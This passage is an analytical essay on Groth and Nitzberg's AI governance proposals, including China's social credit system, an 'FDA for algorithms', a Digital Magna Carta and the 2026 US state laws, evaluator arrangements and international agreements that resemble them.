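Groth and Nitzberg expect countries' approaches to AI to clash over values, trust and power. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, Bradford (2023) similarly contrasts an American vision of economic and political freedom with a Chinese vision of technological progress combined with state control. In the United States, private companies hold much of the power, and Groth sees a deep lack of trust between political camps. In China, the state can direct the companies. The European Union has few large platforms of its own, and Groth could name only SAP and Spotify in the Tufts podcast. The EU's power comes mainly from rules such as its data protection law, which foreign companies have to follow if they want European customers.

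Groth treated surveillance as a problem outside China as well, pointing out that American police used facial recognition and crime-predicting software, and that courts used AI to help set bail. In 2025 he added that more than half of the countries using surveillance tools were liberal democracies. That is a useful corrective, but a count of countries does not show how heavily each one uses the tools or whether a citizen can challenge the result in court.

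Culture may well influence what people in China will tolerate, as *The AI Generation* argues, but Taiwan shares much of the Taoist and Confucian heritage and has a very different government. Political institutions probably explain more of the difference in how the state uses data than culture does.

Groth's account of China's social credit system needs more correction. He said in 2019 that three systems in use examined the life of "anybody" in China and assigned points on a scale such as zero to 800, giving people with higher scores more privileges. Vincent Brussee, then an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, rejected this popular picture in *China's social credit score – untangling myth from reality* (2022). China has no national score for every citizen. The system is mainly a collection of government records and blacklists, and much of it concerns whether companies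 obey regulations. Some cities have experimented with points, and Alibaba's financial affiliate ran a voluntary commercial score called Sesame Credit, which foreign reporters often confused with the government's system.

The travel bans Groth mentioned are real, but they come from blacklists rather than low scores, chiefly a court list of people who have failed to obey judgments such as orders to repay a debt. He also seems to have swapped his figures. He spoke of 11 million blocked train journeys and 4.4 million flights, whereas Chinese state media had reported about 11 million flights and 4 million high-speed train journeys in 2018. A blacklist can still be unjust, especially if it is hard to get off, and China watches its citizens in many other ways. But critics who focus on a universal score, which does not exist, will overlook the courts and agencies that impose the penalties.

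### More dangerous than nuclear arms?

Groth claimed that data and AI are "potentially much more dangerous" than nuclear or other physical arms. He gave three reasons in the podcast: harmless applications can become surveillance tools or weapons, algorithms are harder to observe than the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and code can spread to a billion households at the push of a button.

These are good reasons to think AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, but they are weak evidence of how much damage it can do. A nuclear war could kill millions of people in an afternoon, and most misuse of data does far less harm. To show that AI is more dangerous, Groth would need to describe a comparable catastrophe, such as an AI-designed pandemic or a system that escapes human control, and give some idea of how likely it is, but he did neither in the interview.

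Even on control, the contrast between nuclear technology and AI is less sharp than Groth suggested. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. And while a finished program is easy to hide and copy, training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to conceal. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres much as they visit enrichment plants. Groth's point about speed is strongest once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because inspectors would then have far less to inspect.

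## What the authors want individuals, firms and governments to do

Groth, Nitzberg and Zehr first recommend that readers know who controls their data and which decisions they are handing to machines. This is sensible, but it only helps with practices that people can find out about. Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito describe two products in *Rules for Robots*, an article from about early 2018 for the journal of Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. One is a Barbie doll that collected information about how children played and spoke, and stored it on Mattel's servers. Customers would not accept this, and the doll is no longer on the market. The other is software from Scientific Revenue, a Californian start-up, that helps makers of mobile games set a separate price for each player. A player sees only her own price and cannot tell that someone else would pay less. However careful she is, she depends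 on the company to disclose the practice, or on a law that makes it do so.

The authors therefore ask more of firms and governments. They want ethics committees with published criteria, and independent tests of how a system affects people. Without published criteria, a committee can approve whatever its employer wants. For example, Groth and colleagues imagine a medical AI that technology firms, hospital chains and insurers develop together, and ask whether its advice would put the patient's interests first. A committee could publish a rule that the insurer's costs must not affect the recommended treatment. Independent testers could then check whether the system follows the rule by giving it pairs of cases that differ only in what the insurer would save, and seeing whether the advice changes.

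Governments need such rules too. Groth and colleagues wrote that courts in Wisconsin and Florida used software to judge how risky defendants were, and that judges could not explain its logic because neural networks are so complex. But with COMPAS, the best-known tool of this kind in both states, the obstacle was that its maker treated the formula as a trade secret. A rule requiring the criteria to be published would have solved that problem, while better methods of explaining neural networks would not have.

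A committee has little power if the firm appoints its members and can ignore them. Groth and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the technology industry's own efforts, such as the Partnership on AI, which they thought were partly meant to preempt restrictive laws. Independent tests are harder to ignore if someone has the authority to act on the results.

### Digital clinical trials

In their 2019 Wired article, Groth and Nitzberg proposed giving that authority to an expert agency. CHAI called it an "FDA for algorithms", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Certain triggers would bring a system under review. Its developer would simulate its effects on society, then test it on a small group of users, and release it to everyone only after it had passed both stages.

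Andrew Tutt had a similar idea in *An FDA for Algorithms*, which proposes an agency that would sort algorithms into classes by their design, complexity and potential for harm, including harm through misuse. The agency could keep an algorithm off the market until trials proved it safe and effective, and could make companies disclose information.

Suppose a social network with 50 million users wants to replace the software that ranks its feed, and its size triggers a review. The developer builds a simulation with artificial users whose tastes can shift, and lets the software choose their posts for several simulated months. Testers can look up these users' tastes, so they can see whether the software gets clicks by finding posts that suit people or by changing what people like. This is very hard to establish with real users. But programmers must decide in advance how easily the artificial users'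 tastes shift, and nobody knows the right figure. If they set it too low, the software may seem harmless in the simulation and still change what real users like.

Next, 2,000 volunteers join a trial. Half get the new feed, half keep the old one, and all answer questions about their mood and opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed shifted political opinion by 0.12 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 2,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size at the usual 5% significance level, so 2,000 is almost enough. The number needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a shift of 0.027, which Stray and colleagues found when they tested alternative feeds, takes about 43,000 people. Surveying people before the trial as well as after reduces these numbers, but 2,000 volunteers would still probably miss such a small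 effect, even though it could matter across 50 million users.

If the trial finds no serious harm, the network releases the feed. It might leave 1% of users on the old version for a year so the agency can continue the comparison.

The lasting shift in opinion on X is also a good reason to test before release, because a regulator that waits for harm may be unable to reverse it.

However, a small trial can miss small effects, and it also misses the effect Clementson described, of a ranking system on what people post. The network could capture some of that effect by giving the feed to whole towns and comparing them with others, but the trial would then be much larger and would include people who had not volunteered.

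Unlike a pill, software can also change after approval, and a network may update its ranking every day. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that the FDA has struggled to adapt its trial requirements to algorithms, a fast-changing technology. The paper also cites a survey of 41 randomised trials of medical algorithms, in which 93% of the completed assessments measured outcomes without analysing the model's errors. Such a trial can show that patients did better, but it gives little idea of how the next version will behave. An agency could approve a range of changes in advance and require a new trial for anything outside it, though it would need skilled inspectors to judge which changes fall within the range.

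People would also struggle to agree on what counts as harm. A drug regulator can count deaths and side effects, but a regulator of feeds would have to decide whether a small shift towards one party's priorities is harmful. Politicians would probably appoint the people who decide. It would be safer to let the agency block a release only for harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as more self-harm or fraud, and have it publish its other findings.

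### The Digital Magna Carta

The authors' largest proposal is a global charter. The World Economic Forum (2017) published their call for a "Magna Carta for the Global AI Economy" in September 2017, a year before the book's first edition. The original Magna Carta was the 1215 charter in which rebellious barons made King John of England accept limits on his power. It restricted his taxes, gave aristocrats more say in his decisions and even granted serfs some rights. Groth and Nitzberg call the intelligent machine the "new potentate" and argue that people need a similar document to balance its power with their own.

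The new charter would set out rights, responsibilities and rules of accountability, but the authors left most of the content open. *Rules for Robots* contains nine questions for the drafters and no draft clauses. Groth and colleagues ask how to protect freedom of choice and privacy while meeting society's needs, and whether people may opt out of AI. Other questions concern AI in elections and education, falsified or discriminatory data, and the retraining of workers when firms automate. *AI & Global Governance* (Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito, October 2018) lists only five questions and drops those about opting out and retraining. That is a pity, because those two might have led to rights that an ordinary person could claim.

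The Cambrian Congress would draft the charter. Governments, companies, academics, campaign groups and citizens would take part in person or online, which would keep the cost of participation low. In the 2018 version, the Congress could be part of the United Nations or independent. A permanent staff would track developments in AI, and participants would debate them in public sessions. Groth and colleagues thought the international financial institutions set up after the Second World War were a poor model, because countries such as China, India, Russia and Nigeria needed a real say. They also expected trouble hiring staff, since internet companies were paying AI specialists several million dollars a year.

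The permanent staff could evaluate what companies and governments were doing, but Groth and colleagues gave it no power to punish them. Their ninth question is what kind of institution and "governance mechanisms" the world needs, which leaves enforcement to the congress.

The barons of 1215 had an army and had taken London before King John agreed to Magna Carta. Groth and Nitzberg describe 25 barons negotiating with the king, but the 25 were a committee that the charter created to police him. If he failed to correct a breach within 40 days, they could seize his castles and lands. Within about ten weeks the pope had annulled the charter at John's request, and civil war followed. Magna Carta survived because the government of John's son needed its subjects' support and reissued it, including in 1225 in return for a tax.

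Any agreement would have to bind the companies and states that control the machines, because machines can't sign a charter or be deterred by force. States can coerce companies by fining them, keeping them out of a market or restricting their access to chips and electricity, but nobody can coerce the United States or China in the same way. Each can offer to restrain itself if the other does too, and smaller countries can bargain with access to their customers, but either power could withdraw.

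Another difficulty is that the companies the authors call "digital barons" already hold much of the power and would have seats at the congress. Groth and Nitzberg admit that Magna Carta was full of "special-interest provisions", and the companies would have good reason to write some of their own. But Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution*, argues that a few private firms are already writing the rules for AI without involving citizens. An open congress could improve on that even if the companies had too much influence in it.

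The Publishers Weekly reviewer called the charter perhaps "overly idealistic", which was a fair criticism. Groth and colleagues wanted all participants to accept that innovation, openness and equity outweigh sovereignty and national interests. Governments rarely accept this, and Groth himself has since advised Germany and Kazakhstan to strengthen their sovereignty over computing.

The authors reply that without a charter people will not trust AI enough to gain from it. Hundreds of millions of people have since started using ChatGPT and its rivals with no charter in place, so the claim was too strong for everyday use. But people use many things they do not fully trust, and a bank or a hospital needs better reasons to use AI than a curious individual does. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), banks and other regulated companies could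 come to treat a government check on AI models as a seal of inspection. That trust would come from the inspection, which a country can carry out without waiting for a global charter.

### Rules and inspections in 2026

Three American states have passed laws that resemble parts of the authors' programme. Many people had called for such measures, so the resemblance is not evidence that the book influenced them. The Paypers outlined the three laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

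| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

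A published safety framework is close to the authors' idea of published criteria, and the Illinois audits come closest to independent testing. But a yearly audit of a developer is very different from a pre-release trial of how a product affects people. The California and New York laws also focus on catastrophic harm, so they wouldn't cover a feed that slowly changed its users' opinions.

Some companies have given outside evaluators inside access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential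 information and ask for delays. Such evaluators can learn far more about a company than an ethics committee that meets a few times a year. However, the companies chose the evaluators, and the effects on the public still need to be measured separately.

The federal government has not created an agency that can refuse to approve a model. In July 2026 the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026)). Two weeks later the White House was reportedly exploring a safety regulator (PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026)). In August it settled on a voluntary framework under which companies are to share previews of powerful models with the government before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework somewhat resembles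 the review that Groth and Nitzberg wanted, but it doesn't give the government the power to stop a release.

The criteria for deciding which models to review are also questionable. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that cheaper open models would be exempt. This spares small developers, but a model's price is a poor guide to its influence. A cheap model that anyone can download may reach more people than an expensive one, and its developer cannot recall it. CBS News also reported, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House did not publish the finished framework. That makes the framework less useful for building trust, because a bank has little reason to rely on a test without knowing what it involves.

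### International agreements

No international agreement has the scope of the Digital Magna Carta. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the closest in content. It binds the countries that ratify it, and it covers several of the authors' questions, including privacy, discrimination and the protection of democracy. But it lets each country choose how to apply the principles to private companies, and it exempts national security. China, India, Russia and Nigeria, the countries Groth and colleagues particularly wanted to include, did not take part in the negotiations.

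The United Nations came closer to creating the congress in August 2025, when the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The two look much like the research staff and public sessions that Groth and colleagues had proposed seven years earlier, but neither can make binding rules.

The United States and China have made narrower agreements with each other. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that in September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

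The same month, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Groth and colleagues had warned that without an inclusive congress, countries might form rival clubs, and this pact looks like one.

### Groth's later views on regulation

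Groth has become less hopeful about global rules, judging by his interview with Capgemini. The interview dates from 2025, since it mentions the Paris AI summit and Microsoft's Majorana chip, both from February of that year. On regulating generative AI, he said the United States had shifted its attention from safety to economic and geopolitical competition, especially with China, and that "accelerationists" such as Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had largely won. He still expected new American rules, presented as security measures.

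He thought Europe had overregulated. He respected its data protection law and its AI Act, but said compliance cost too much and investors were not funding the start-ups that had to pay for it. The authors had earlier praised Europe for protecting privacy. Both opinions can be right, since a law can protect citizens well and still be hard on small companies.

But Groth's complaint about Europe also applies to digital clinical trials. A large company could afford the simulations, the volunteers and a year of monitoring, while a start-up might run out of money before it got approval. The agency could exempt systems with few users, but a popular new product might then reach millions of people before anyone tested it.

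Groth said that working with China was crucial to global regulation and that results might take five years or more, which means 2030 at the earliest. The agreements of autumn 2026 are consistent with that estimate, since the two governments are talking but are still far from common rules for companies.

In the same interview he called the lack of trust, above all in governments, the most underestimated force in technology and politics. This complicates the case for the charter, which he and Nitzberg had proposed as a way to create trust. If people trust governments least, a charter that governments helped to write may not reassure them. Published tests by independent inspectors may reassure them more.
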